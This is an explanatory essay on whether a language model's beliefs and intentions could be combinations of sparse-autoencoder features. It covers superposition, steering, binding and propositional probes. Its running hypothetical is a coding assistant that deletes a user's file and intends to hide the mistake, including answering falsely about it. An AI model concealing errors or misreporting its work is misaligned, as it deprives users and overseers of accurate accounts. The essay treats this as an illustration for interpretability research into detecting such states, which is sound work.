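# Mental States as Combinations of Sparse Features in Neural Networks

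## What sparse features and mental states are

A large language model is a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. As it runs, it computes long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. Interpretability researchers try to explain these numbers in terms people can understand. One of their methods turns each long list into a short list of active "sparse features", many of which seem to stand for something people can name, such as a bridge, a city or sadness. A bolder hypothesis is that a model's intention or belief is a combination of such features active at the same time. Judging that hypothesis takes some background in machine learning, to understand the features, and in philosophy of mind, to understand the mental states.

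### Activation vectors

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer changes the numbers, partly based on the tokens that came before. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation vector. If the list has d entries, the vector is a point in a d-dimensional space called activation space. A neuron is a single entry in the list, though strictly the term applies only in layers where the architecture gives single entries a special role.

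Trying to understand a neural network one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

### Concepts as directions

The leading alternative is that concepts correspond to directions in activation space, which may involve many neurons. An old result with word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words) illustrates the idea. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen", as though there were one direction for gender and another for royalty. On this view, an activation vector is a sum of the directions for the concepts present in the input, each multiplied by a strength.

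Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, separate two assumptions. The linear representation hypothesis says that activations are sums of this kind. The sparsity hypothesis adds that a typical sum needs far fewer than d directions. They built a measure of sparsity, checked it on artificial data whose sparsity they knew, and applied it to several families of small models, including BERT and GPT-2. By this measure, the token embeddings were much sparser than random data, and so were the activations in every layer of the four BERT models they tested. This is decent evidence that sparse sums approximate the activations of small models well, but it doesn't show that the models compute with those directions.

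A network can represent far more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles to each other. Researchers call this superposition. A space of d dimensions has only d directions exactly at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with d. When one concept is active, others whose directions are not quite perpendicular to it also appear slightly active. This interference stays small enough to filter out if most concepts are absent most of the time.

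Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this in tiny networks trained to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, but the general tradeoff has become standard theory. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a textbook-style treatment, in which packing rare or unimportant features together does little harm to performance, while common features and those that tolerate little error tend to get directions that overlap less with others.

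Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, give an example small enough to work by hand. Suppose a network has two dimensions in which to represent three colours. It can give them three directions spread evenly round a circle:

- red = (1, 0)
- green = (−0.5, 0.866)
- blue = (−0.5, −0.866)

A mixture of colours is then a weighted sum of these. Different mixtures can produce the same point. For example, a dark red produces the same point as a salmon pink that contains all three colours. But if a mixture never contains more than two colours, only one mixture can produce each point.

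### The sparse autoencoder

Finding the recipe is the job of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a simple two-layer network that researchers train on activation vectors from a language model while the language model itself stays frozen. In the notation of Bricken and colleagues, the first layer, the encoder, takes an activation vector x and computes

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

Here b_d is an offset that the SAE learns and subtracts from every vector. W_e is a table of numbers with one row per feature, and multiplying by it scores the vector against each row. The second offset, b_e, shifts each score up or down, so it can act as a threshold. ReLU then replaces every negative score with zero. The result, f, has one entry for each feature, and nearly all the entries are zero. A feature is active when its entry is above zero.

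The second layer, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original vector from f alone:

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each column of W_d is one feature's direction in activation space. The decoder multiplies the direction of each active feature by that feature's strength, adds them up, and puts the offset back. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes the total activation, with weight λ. Nothing in the loss refers to meaning, so it is a surprising empirical finding that many of the resulting features make sense to people.

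In the three-colour example, suppose red and green are both present at strength 1. The activation vector is (1, 0) + (−0.5, 0.866) = (0.5, 0.866). For simplicity, suppose also that both offsets are zero and that each row of W_e is twice the colour's direction. The encoder's scores are then 1 for red, 1 for green and −2 for blue. ReLU changes the −2 to 0, so f = (1, 1, 0), and the decoder adds the red and green directions, which recovers the original vector exactly. The penalty is 2λ. Strengths of (2, 2, 1) would produce the same vector, because the three directions cancel when added in equal parts, but the penalty would be 5λ, which makes (1, 1, 0), with fewer active features, the better solution.

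This encoder is hand-made and easy to break. If green has only half the strength of red, its score falls to exactly zero and the list shows only red. Trained SAEs are better but also have faults. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether a network is really composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact.

Later designs change the activation function or the penalty, but *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (October 2026) still gives nearly the same basic equation.

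### How many features, and how many at once

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the study that made SAEs widely known, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic released in March 2024. The largest SAE had 33,554,432 features. About 65% of those were dead, meaning they were never active over a sample of ten million tokens, which left roughly 12 million in use.

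*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) puts the number of features active at a given time at around 100. The study itself gives a looser figure of fewer than 300 active features per token, on average, for all three SAEs. Either way, the active features are a tiny fraction of the dictionary. They also give an incomplete description of the activations, because the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance, which leaves up to 35% unexplained.

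Even one word activates several features that overlap in meaning. On "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the strongest feature was for that bridge. The next four responded to the word "bridge" in many languages, to phrases involving "Golden Gate", to "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and to landmarks such as Machu Picchu. Features can also combine to specify something that none of them specifies alone. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state" would together be enough to specify New York City. So the idea that combinations of features carry content is already part of this research, at least for concepts.

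### Why a label is a hypothesis

The features an SAE learns are numbered but not named. To name one, researchers collect the passages of text on which it is most active and look for what those passages have in common. An SAE can have millions of features, too many for people to name by hand, so another language model usually writes the descriptions. To check a description, researchers often give it to a model and have the model predict how active the feature will be on new passages.

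Labels obtained this way can be good. Templeton and colleagues chose four features that were easy to interpret and had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate how well about 1,000 activations of each feature matched its label. Nearly all the strong activations matched. Weak activations matched less well; the Golden Gate Bridge feature, for instance, was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. It is harder to measure how often a feature fails to activate on text that its label describes, and nobody had a reliable way to do so.

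A label can also be too narrow or too broad. One feature was active on a misspelt variable name in a piece of code, which suggested "typo". But it ignored typos in English prose and responded to division by zero, so "error in code" was the better guess. A feature might also respond dependably to a topic without affecting anything else in the network. The subtitle of *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes a related problem, in which the label "names an activation regime rather than a causal axis". This matters for claims about mental states, because a feature labelled "deception" may be active when the text is about deception, even if the model isn't deceiving anyone.

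### Steering and ablation

To find out what a feature does, researchers intervene on it. Steering adds the feature's direction to the activations while the model runs, and ablation removes it. Templeton and colleagues did both by clamping. They split each activation vector into the SAE's reconstruction and the leftover error. They then set one feature's strength to a chosen value in the reconstruction, added the error back unchanged, and ran the later layers on the result. When they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest observed value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

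They usually had to push features beyond any value seen in ordinary text before anything interesting happened. They suspected that a feature normally works alongside several related ones, so moving it alone has a weak effect. They did not test this guess, but if it is right, it counts somewhat in favour of thinking in terms of combinations of features. At around a hundred times the maximum value, the model tends to produce nonsense.

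Ablation is the gentler test because it sets a feature to zero where it was active. Given the text *John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels*, removing the features labeled "need or desire to be alone" and "sadness" lowered the odds of "sad" against "happy" the most. In another example, about the basketball player Kobe Bryant, only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal had the largest effect. Ranking features by how active they are is therefore a poor way to find the ones that most affect the output.

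The two kinds of evidence match two old ideas about what gives an internal state its content. Chalmers describes one idea as saying that content depends on information, meaning what the state correlates with in the world or the input, and the other as saying that it depends on use, meaning the processing and behaviour the state drives. Labels are based on information, while steering and ablation provide evidence of use. Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither information nor use is enough alone.

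### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Most of the mental states at issue are propositional attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* gives their general form as "S A that P", where S is a subject, A is an attitude, and P is a proposition that a sentence can express. For example, Roshini believes that snow is white, and Jake hopes that Kelli kissed Ahmed. The attitude and the proposition can vary separately, so one person can fear the same thing that another hopes for.

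The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a belief as the attitude of taking something to be the case, which need not involve reflection. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a belief typically leads a person to rely on it in reasoning and to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if it were true.

A desire is the attitude of wanting something to be the case, as when Chalmers wants Australia to win the Ashes. Roughly, a system desires an outcome when it acts in ways that would bring about that outcome if its beliefs were true.

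An intention is directed at something a person means to do, such as eating lunch soon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes intending to do something later, acting now with a further intention, and doing something intentionally.

These functional descriptions identify a state by its role in reasoning and action, whatever it is made of. Read broadly, they cover very simple systems. Chalmers allows that a thermostat plausibly represents the current temperature and has a goal temperature, and he proposes a broader notion of attitude that does not require a mind. This notion leaves open whether a system with such attitudes is conscious.

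The last distinction is between occurrent states, which are active now, and dispositional states, which are lasting tendencies that may be inactive. Someone watching a sparrow take a dust bath may be thinking that birds are cute. An hour later, busy with something else, she still believes it, but only dispositionally. Chalmers suggests that in a neural network, occurrent attitudes would lie in the activations and dispositional ones in the weights, the numbers set by training, which stay the same from one token to the next.

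An SAE reads activation vectors, so a snapshot of active features can show at most what is occurrent at one layer on one token. A model answering a tax question may have no active feature for France, yet it will answer "Paris" if asked for the country's capital. The missing feature is therefore no evidence against the standing belief. Sometimes the SAE has no feature for something the model knows. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them.

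"At best" is also needed because an active concept is not yet an attitude. To use Chalmers's example, a system that believes an earthquake has happened is in a very different state from one that has an earthquake as its goal, but a feature for earthquakes could be active in both.

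## Four ways a mental state could be a combination of features

If an active feature for earthquakes is not enough for a belief or a goal, perhaps several features active together are. But "a combination of features" can mean at least four things, which lead to different predictions.

Suppose a coding assistant accidentally deletes a user's file and, while summarizing its work, forms the intention to hide the mistake from the user. Suppose also that an SAE trained on one of the model's layers has features labelled "concealment", "mistake", "assistant" and "user". These features are invented for illustration, and their labels could be wrong in the same ways as real labels.

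### The four versions

As before, f_i is the strength of feature i. "Together" can mean on the same token or within a stated stretch of tokens.

- Single-feature version: there is one feature k such that the model has the intention exactly when f_k > 0.
- Set version: there is a set S of two or more features such that the model has the intention exactly when every feature in S is active together.
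- Graded version: there is a set S and a range of strengths such that the model has the intention exactly when the strengths of the features in S fall in that range. The range might be a minimum for each feature, or a condition such as "concealment" being twice as strong as "confession".
- Structured version: there is a set S and certain relations among its members such that the model has the intention exactly when the features are active and stand in those relations. Here the relations would specify that the assistant does the concealing, that the mistake is what it conceals, and that the user is the one kept in the dark.

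The single-feature version requires the SAE to have one feature for the whole intention. This feature should be inactive when the model is only reading about mistakes or about people hiding things. Ablating the "mistake" feature should make no difference as long as the feature for the whole intention stays active.

The set version predicts that the member features are also active in other contexts. "Mistake" would be active during ordinary debugging, and "concealment" during a summary of a spy novel. Removing any one member should end the intention, but changing their strengths should not affect it unless one reaches zero. The set version also explains how a model could form a new intention, by combining familiar features. But it implies that the same active features always amount to the same intention, which is hard to accept because all four features could also be active when the assistant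 notices that the user is hiding a mistake from it.

On the graded version, a change in the strength of features can change the model's state, even if no feature switches on or off. "Concealment" and "confession" might both be active while the assistant drafts its summary. Depending on their relative strengths, the assistant would either be considering whether to own up or have decided not to. If a researcher slowly turned "concealment" up, the assistant's behaviour should change at roughly the same level across prompts.

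In the structured version, the same features at the same strengths can form different states, depending on who is hiding what from whom. If an experimenter could swap the roles without changing any strengths, the model's behaviour should change. This version is the most plausible of the four for an intention involving two parties. However, a list of active features and their strengths would leave out part of the intention, so researchers would also have to find the binding, meaning whatever marks which features belong together.

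### A sign, a cause, or the thing itself

"Exactly when" leaves open how the combination is related to the intention. The combination could be a sign of the intention (the indicator reading), produce the behaviour that the intention explains (the causal reading), or be the intention itself (the constitutive reading). Combining these three readings with the four versions gives twelve claims.

| Version | Indicator reading | Causal reading | Constitutive reading |
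|---|---|---|---|
| Single-feature | One feature is a reliable sign that the assistant means to hide its mistake | Ablating that feature stops the hiding | To have the intention is to have that feature active |
| Set | The features are seldom all active unless the assistant means to hide its mistake | The features produce the hiding only when all are active | To have the intention is to have all of them active |
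| Graded | The strengths separate meaning to hide the mistake from considering it | Moving the strengths across a boundary starts or stops the hiding | To have the intention is to have the features at those strengths |
| Structured | The relations separate hiding a mistake from noticing that the user hides one | Swapping the roles changes what the assistant does | To have the intention is to have the features in those relations |

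An indicator claim can be true even if the causal claim is false. For example, a feature for forced cheerfulness might be active whenever the assistant covers something up. It would be a useful warning sign, but ablating it might make the summary less cheerful without stopping the cover-up.

A causal claim can also be true when the constitutive claim is false. Ablating "mistake" might stop the hiding because the model no longer represents a mistake to hide. The feature would then help cause the intention without being part of it. So an ablation that stops the hiding doesn't by itself show that the feature is part of the intention.

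*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) uses grammatical number to illustrate how researchers can gather both correlational and causal evidence. Researchers train a probe, a simple classifier, to read off a model's activations whether a subject is singular or plural, which tests whether the activations carry that information. They also remove the information and check whether the verbs stop agreeing with their subjects, which tests whether the model uses it.

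Millière and Buckner argue that the activation could pass both tests without representing number, because a representation must be capable of being wrong. So they add a check for cases where the model gives a singular subject a plural verb. If the probe classifies the subject as plural, and resetting the activations to "singular" corrects the verb, that is some evidence that the model had misrepresented the subject. Even this check depends on a theory of what the state is supposed to track. A constitutive claim about intentions similarly needs an account of what makes something an intention, which correlations and ablations alone can't provide.

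### From feature logs to thought logs

To read mental states from features, researchers would have to turn lists of active features into lists of attitudes, and Chalmers sketches how they might do this. The easy part is logging the features, which researchers do by running an SAE alongside the model and recording which ones are active on each token.

Concept logging requires identifying which of those features stand for concepts, since many don't. The "Rwanda" feature plausibly does. But a feature that is active when the model is being sycophantic may just mark a trait of its behaviour, because a system can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy.

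The final goal is thought logging, a running list of the system's propositional attitudes. In Chalmers's chess example, the log records the goal of winning, a judgment with credence (degree of belief) 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. A log for the coding assistant might record a judgment that it deleted the file, then a goal that the user not find out. Chalmers would also like a log to show reasons, by linking earlier attitudes to the later ones they help produce.

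A concept log can't show which proposition a system represents. Chalmers points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a system that represents *Kill humans* and in one that represents *Don't kill humans*.

A feature for each proposition would avoid the problem. Chalmers allows that some features may work this way, and mentions one that seems to encode that a piece of code is unsafe. But he calls it "out of the question" that every proposition has its own feature. The closest he comes to giving a reason is in his discussion of thought logs, where he says a system may have infinitely many attitudes. If it believes p, it arguably also believes "p or q" for every q.

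This is a weak reason on its own because it concerns dispositional beliefs, which an SAE doesn't detect anyway. A network could store p and work out "p or q" when asked. A better argument is based on the number of propositions that might become active. With 1,000 people and 1,000 topics, there are 999 million propositions of the form "X deceived Y about Z", if nobody deceives themselves. That is more than 80 times the number of features in use in the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained. Using one feature for each person, one for each topic and one for deceiving would take only 2,001 features, though the network would also have to keep track of who deceived whom. So the single-feature version can't be true of mental states in general. It might still be true of a few common ones, possibly including hiding one's own mistakes.

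Chalmers also suggests that some features might specify attitudes rather than contents, and that some method of combination might bind them to propositions. A "goal" feature bound to the content *the user doesn't find out* would give an intention or something close to it, while a "judgment" feature bound to the same content would give a belief. This form of the structured version remains a conjecture, and Chalmers says it isn't obvious from published work that SAEs find features for goals or probabilities.

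### An older argument that networks have no beliefs

Long before SAEs, philosophers were asking whether neural networks contain anything like separate beliefs. In the 1980s, modelling the mind with neural networks was called connectionism. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that if a certain kind of connectionist model is the right account of human memory, then people have no beliefs or desires, but they took no position on whether such models are right.

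Their argument starts from folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want. This practice depends on an assumption they call propositional modularity, that attitudes are "functionally discrete, semantically interpretable, states that play a causal role" in producing other attitudes and behaviour.

Discreteness means that a person can gain or lose one belief at a time. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. It also means that one belief can lead a person to a conclusion while another belief that supports it plays no part. Suppose the butler says that he spent the night at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Inspector Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed and that the train is out of service, and either fact is enough to show that the butler is lying. Folk psychology assumes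 that there is usually a fact about whether Clouseau reached his conclusion from one belief, the other or both.

Ramsey and colleagues then built a small network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it to judge whether 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", were true, until its outputs were above 0.9 for all the true propositions and below 0.1 for all the false ones. It also gave the correct output for "Cats have legs", which wasn't in the training set. But every weight helped to store many propositions, and the information about each one was spread across the whole network, so they argued that it made no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one proposition had played a role in a given answer.

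Ramsey and colleagues trained a second network on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". In a traditional model of memory, adding a fact means adding an identifiable part, but these two networks differed in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the new proposition. Although both networks stored the information that dogs have fur, they saw nothing the networks shared, in connectionist terms, that could count as believing it.

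One reply they considered is close to the idea behind features. When the network is given "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take on a particular pattern of activation, a point in a four-dimensional space, so perhaps the belief is that pattern. They objected that beliefs last longer than patterns of activation. A reader has probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it today, but a network has only one pattern at a time. They also rejected the proposal that a lasting belief is a disposition to produce a pattern, because the dispositions in such a network all depend on the same weights, and one can't be active while another is inactive.

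The connectionist Paul Smolensky took a less drastic view in 1988. As Ramsey and colleagues report, he compared the relation between connectionist and traditional models of the mind to that between quantum and classical mechanics. The comparison leaves room for beliefs to survive in the new theory, as planets and billiard balls survived quantum mechanics. Stich replied in *From connectionism to eliminativism* that if Smolensky's project succeeded, the result might be much more revolutionary than Smolensky suggested. He and his co-authors later compared beliefs instead to caloric, a fluid that scientists once thought was heat and now think never existed.

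In *Dealing in Futures*, Clark accepts that science will explain the mind using representations quite different from those of folk psychology, but denies that this counts against folk psychology. He was answering Paul and Patricia Churchland, philosophers who hoped to see folk psychology replaced. If he is right, a model could likewise have an intention even though no particular combination of features inside it is that intention. Chalmers agrees at least that a network can have propositional attitudes without being built around them. On such views, failing to find the right combination would count against the constitutive reading but would not show that the model lacks the intention.

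### Whether sparse features are the missing states

Ramsey and colleagues conceded that their argument would be seriously weakened if someone discovered a hidden encoding that kept propositions separate, but they thought their critics had to show that such an encoding was likely. Sparse features are the best candidate so far. They change the situation because researchers can remove features from an activation vector one at a time, even though the vector is a single pattern.

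Researchers could use Clouseau's inference as a test case. They could give a language model the facts about the butler, ablate the features related to the hotel in one run and those related to the train in another, and see which ablation affects its verdict. The answer might differ from one telling of the story to the next. Ramsey and colleagues thought this kind of question made no sense for their own network.

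But the discrete items here would be features, such as one for hotels or one for being closed, whereas folk psychology needs the *belief that the hotel is closed* to be discrete. A combination of features would have to appear and disappear as a unit without adding or removing other beliefs. The structured version might allow this, but it would be difficult on the set version, where "closed" could equally apply to a nearby shop.

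Active features also can't constitute lasting beliefs, such as the one about kangaroos. They are better suited to an intention that is guiding what the model writes now. Since each SAE is trained on a particular model, two assistants that both intend to hide a mistake might share no features. That would be a problem for a constitutive reading meant to hold across models, but the intention could still be one combination in one assistant and a different combination in the other.

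### The argument from rebuilding

There seems to be a quick way to show that features really are the parts of a model's thoughts. SAEs rebuild activation vectors from features, so the features must be what the activations consist of. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Adding up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength, rebuilds the activation vector.
2. If adding certain things together rebuilds a whole, they are parts of that whole.
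3. So the active features are parts of the activation vector.
4. The activation vector has a meaning.
5. The parts of something with a meaning are parts of its meaning.
6. So the active features are parts of the vector's meaning.

Premise 1 is only approximately true because the reconstructions are imperfect. Premise 2 is true only in a weak sense of "part", the sense in which 2 and 4 are parts of 6. The number 6 is also the sum of 1 and 5, and different sets of directions can likewise rebuild the same vector.

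Grindrod (2026) challenges Premise 5 in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*. He imagines printing every English word on its own sheet of A4 paper and cutting each sheet into ten equal columns. Many columns would be identical, so the same column could help rebuild many different words. Those words would have something in common, but only in how they were printed and cut up, which has no bearing on what they mean.

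The example refutes the argument as it stands. Grindrod is writing about word meaning, and he argues against what he calls the "feature composition view", on which the meaning of "king" might consist of features such as *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*. The same problem arises for mental states. Even a perfect reconstruction of the assistant's activations wouldn't show that the features used in it are parts of the assistant's intention.

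Grindrod also looks at what the parts are like in a real case. He takes the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick* about growing grim, using the small one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied. He chose it because only four features contributed noticeably, which makes it an unusually clean example:

- a feature for "grow" and its other forms, at 45% of its maximum strength
- a feature for words that lead up to "me", "myself" or "I", at 15%
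- a feature for words ending in "-ing", at 12%
- a feature for physical or bodily verbs, at 8%

Together, these features capture much of the word's role in the sentence. But the "grow" feature supplies most of the core meaning, and the others mainly describe grammar and context, so the list fails as a definition of "growing". If intentions turned out the same way, one feature would represent most of the intention and the rest would describe the circumstances, which would favour something close to the single-feature version.

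Features in a larger model don't look much more like basic meanings. In a random sample from Google's Gemma 2 2B, Grindrod found features for salt, roofing materials, air conditioning and pilot credentials. He considers these far too specific to be the building blocks of word meaning. This is a good objection to the feature composition view, but a weaker one to the hypothesis about mental states. An intention to hide a deleted file is about something specific, so its parts can be specific too, and they don't have to be the smallest possible parts.

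Feature strengths are also hard to interpret. Grindrod asks what it would mean to halve the strength of *royal* in "king", when being royal doesn't seem to come in degrees. The same question applies to every feature in the graded version. Credences do come in degrees, so half the strength might mean less confidence. It is less clear what a half-strength *user* feature would contribute to an intention to deceive the user. Very low strengths might also be interference from other features, in which case the set version would be wrong to count every feature above zero.

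The best reply to the example of the printed columns is that people can interpret many features but not the columns, and that removing a feature can change the model's output in the way its label suggests, as ablating "sadness" did. Cutting a column out of a printed word doesn't change the word's meaning in any comparable way.

Grindrod accepts much of this. He says the interpretability of features suggests that they may be basic constituents of meaning, and that successful steering suggests they play a causal role. He also describes work by Lindsey and colleagues (2025) that traced how a model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for capitals and states led to one for Texas, which made "Austin" more likely. This would be hard to explain if the features were meaningless.

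So the reply gives good reason, without premise 5, to treat many individual features as meaningful, but it doesn't automatically extend to combinations. "Concealment", "mistake", "assistant" and "user" could each have its own meaning and effect, and their combined effect could still be only the sum of those four effects. To function as an intention, the combination would have to do something that the separate effects don't explain, such as making the assistant leave the deleted file out of its summary and then answer falsely when the user asks where the file went.

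## How features combine into a thought about who does what

Knowing which features are active isn't enough to tell who is doing what to whom. For example, features labelled "user", "assistant", "deceive" and "intend" should all be active whether the user intends to deceive the assistant or the other way around.

The relative strengths of the "user" and "assistant" features are weak evidence of which one is the deceiver. "User" might be more active simply because the passage is mostly about the user. Something else has to mark who is deceiving whom, and identifying it means solving a version of the binding problem, which long predates SAEs.

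### The problem before language models

In *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function* (1981), the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg described a problem with how brains represent several objects at once. If a brain represents each object by a pattern of active neurons, then two objects produce overlapping patterns, and nothing marks which neurons belong to which pattern. A red square and a blue circle would activate the same neurons as a blue square and a red circle. He proposed that neurons representing the same object fire in synchrony, and that neurons representing the other object fire at different times.

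Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) pointed out in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They called this property systematicity and argued that it exists because thoughts, like sentences, have a structure whose parts can be rearranged. A connectionist network that merely activates a node for each part has no such structure, so it could be capable of one thought but not the other. They accepted that someone could build a network with structured representations, but thought it would just implement the traditional theory.

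### A feature for each role

The simplest fix is to have a separate feature for each party in each role, such as "user as deceiver" and "assistant as deceived", so that the two situations activate different sets of features. The earlier example, with 1,000 people and 1,000 topics, would then need only 3,001 features (2,000 for people in roles, 1,000 for topics and one for deceiving), compared with 999 million if each whole proposition had its own feature.

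Features that each pair one party with one role can identify who is deceiving whom only when there is one deception at a time. Suppose the user is deceiving the assistant while Alice is deceiving Bob. The active features are "user as deceiver", "Alice as deceiver", "assistant as deceived" and "Bob as deceived". The same four would be active if the user were deceiving Bob and Alice were deceiving the assistant.

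It also does not explain systematicity, because a network could learn "user as deceiver" without learning "user as deceived". This may matter little in practice, since language models train on text that has people in all sorts of roles.

### Separate tokens

Language models have a rough equivalent of von der Malsburg's timing, because each token has its own activation vector. In "The user deceived the assistant", the "user" feature can be active on one token and the "assistant" feature on another, so the two patterns don't have to share a vector.

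But the model has to connect one token to another. In "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru", the vector for "Alice" can't contain anything about Laos, because each token's vector is computed only from that token and the ones before it. When someone later asks where Alice lives, the model needs a way to find "Laos" rather than "Peru".

A language model may not gather all the information in a passage into a single vector by the end. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tests this with texts in which the objects in seven boxes change. Probes on the final token of Llama-3.1-70B found no consistent record of the overall state of the boxes. A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, since the record might be there in a form that the probe can't decode. Still, the result suggests that an SAE applied to one token could miss much of the information the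 model tracks.

### Tensor products

Smolensky gave a more systematic answer in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures in Connectionist Systems* (1990). Each role has a vector, and so does each filler, meaning whatever occupies a role. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every entry of the filler's vector by every entry of the role's vector, which gives their tensor product, written ⊗. The network then adds up the tensor products for all the roles.

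Two-dimensional vectors are enough to show how it works:

- user = (1, 0)
- assistant = (0, 1)
- deceiver = (1, 1)
- deceived = (1, −1)

If the user deceives the assistant, the bound pairs are

user ⊗ deceiver = (1, 1, 0, 0)

assistant ⊗ deceived = (0, 0, 1, −1)

and their sum is (1, 1, 1, −1). If the assistant deceives the user, the pairs are (0, 0, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 0, 0), and the sum is (1, −1, 1, 1). The two thoughts now have different vectors, whereas adding the four original vectors without multiplying gives (3, 1) in both cases.

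The network can also recover who did what. To find the deceiver in (1, 1, 1, −1), we split the list into the pairs (1, 1) and (1, −1), take the dot product of each pair with the deceiver vector (1, 1), and divide each result by 2, that vector's squared length. The first pair gives 1 and the second gives 0, so the answer is (1, 0), the user. The same steps on (1, −1, 1, 1) give (0, 1), the assistant.

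Tensor products explain systematicity, because a network that can bind the user to one role can bind it to another by the same multiplication. But the representations grow quickly. Binding a filler vector with 500 entries to a role vector with 10 produces 5,000 entries, and putting one such thought inside another, as in "the assistant believes that the user intends to deceive it", takes 50,000.

An SAE might not reveal that a model was using tensor products. The product for the user as deceiver always points in the direction (1, 1, 0, 0), so an SAE could learn it as one feature and the product for the assistant as deceiver as another. These would look like the role-specific features listed above, with no sign that one rule had generated them all. Like those features, the sum of the products doesn't show which deceiver goes with which victim when there are two deceptions at once, so the model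 needs a further label to pair them.

### Binding vectors in language models

Language models do seem to use labels of this kind. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short passages in which, for example, Alice lives in France's capital and Bob in Thailand's, and then asked which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the model adds a matching label, called a binding ID, to the two members of each pair:

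- activation for "Alice" = vector for Alice + name label 0
- activation for "France" = vector for France + country label 0
- activation for "Bob" = vector for Bob + name label 1
- activation for "Thailand" = vector for Thailand + country label 1

To say where Bob lives, the model looks for the country whose label has the same number as Bob's.

If this is right, swapping the labels should swap the answers. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between label 1 and label 0 by averaging over 500 samples, so that the particular names and countries cancelled out. They then added the difference to Alice's activation and subtracted it from Bob's. Before the swap, LLaMA-30b gave the answer that fitted the passage at least 99% of the time. Afterwards it did so at most 1% of the time, because it now placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the labels on the countries had nearly the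 same effect. Swapping both restored the original answers, as expected, and random vectors of the same size had no effect.

This is close to the experiment that the structured version required, swapping the relations without changing the strengths of the features. The model also used the swapped pairs in further reasoning. In another test, it had to infer which colour Elizabeth likes from the city she lives in and a list of the colour liked in each city. The swap cut LLaMA-65b's accuracy from 73–79% to 24–26%. This is some evidence that the pairs play the role in inference that a belief should, although Feng and Steinhardt say they use "believes" only for brevity.

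The labels are fairly general. Labels taken from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on a three-person version of the capitals task, compared with 88% for the capitals task's own labels and about 31% for random ones. Mixtures of labels also worked as long as they were far enough apart, which suggests the labels occupy a continuous region of activation space.

But models don't bind everything this way. Given a multiple-choice question with the options listed first, a 13-billion-parameter model stored each option and its letter together in the activations at the end of that option. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on ten binding tasks. Finding a bound item by its position in the list worked well near the beginning and end of the context but poorly in the middle. The models also used a lexical mechanism, which finds an item through the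 identity of its partner, and a reflexive one, which points directly to the item. So researchers may not be able to find all of a model's bindings in one place.

### Reading out whole propositions

If bound tokens carry matching labels, researchers should be able to use those labels to read propositions from a model's activations. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, did this with Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Each input passage described where two people live, what they do for work and what they like to eat, which makes six propositions, such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

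They used four probes to detect names, countries, occupations and foods on individual tokens. To pair the results, they looked for a binding subspace, a small set of directions in which bound tokens resemble each other:

1. Take a passage about two people and shift their labels to the midpoint, so that the model can only guess who lives where.
2. Add a vector x to one name and a vector y to its country, and subtract the same vectors from the other pair.
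3. Measure F(x, y), the average probability that the model gives the right country.
4. Compute the matrix of second derivatives H = ∇x∇yF, which records which pairs of directions restore the right answer.

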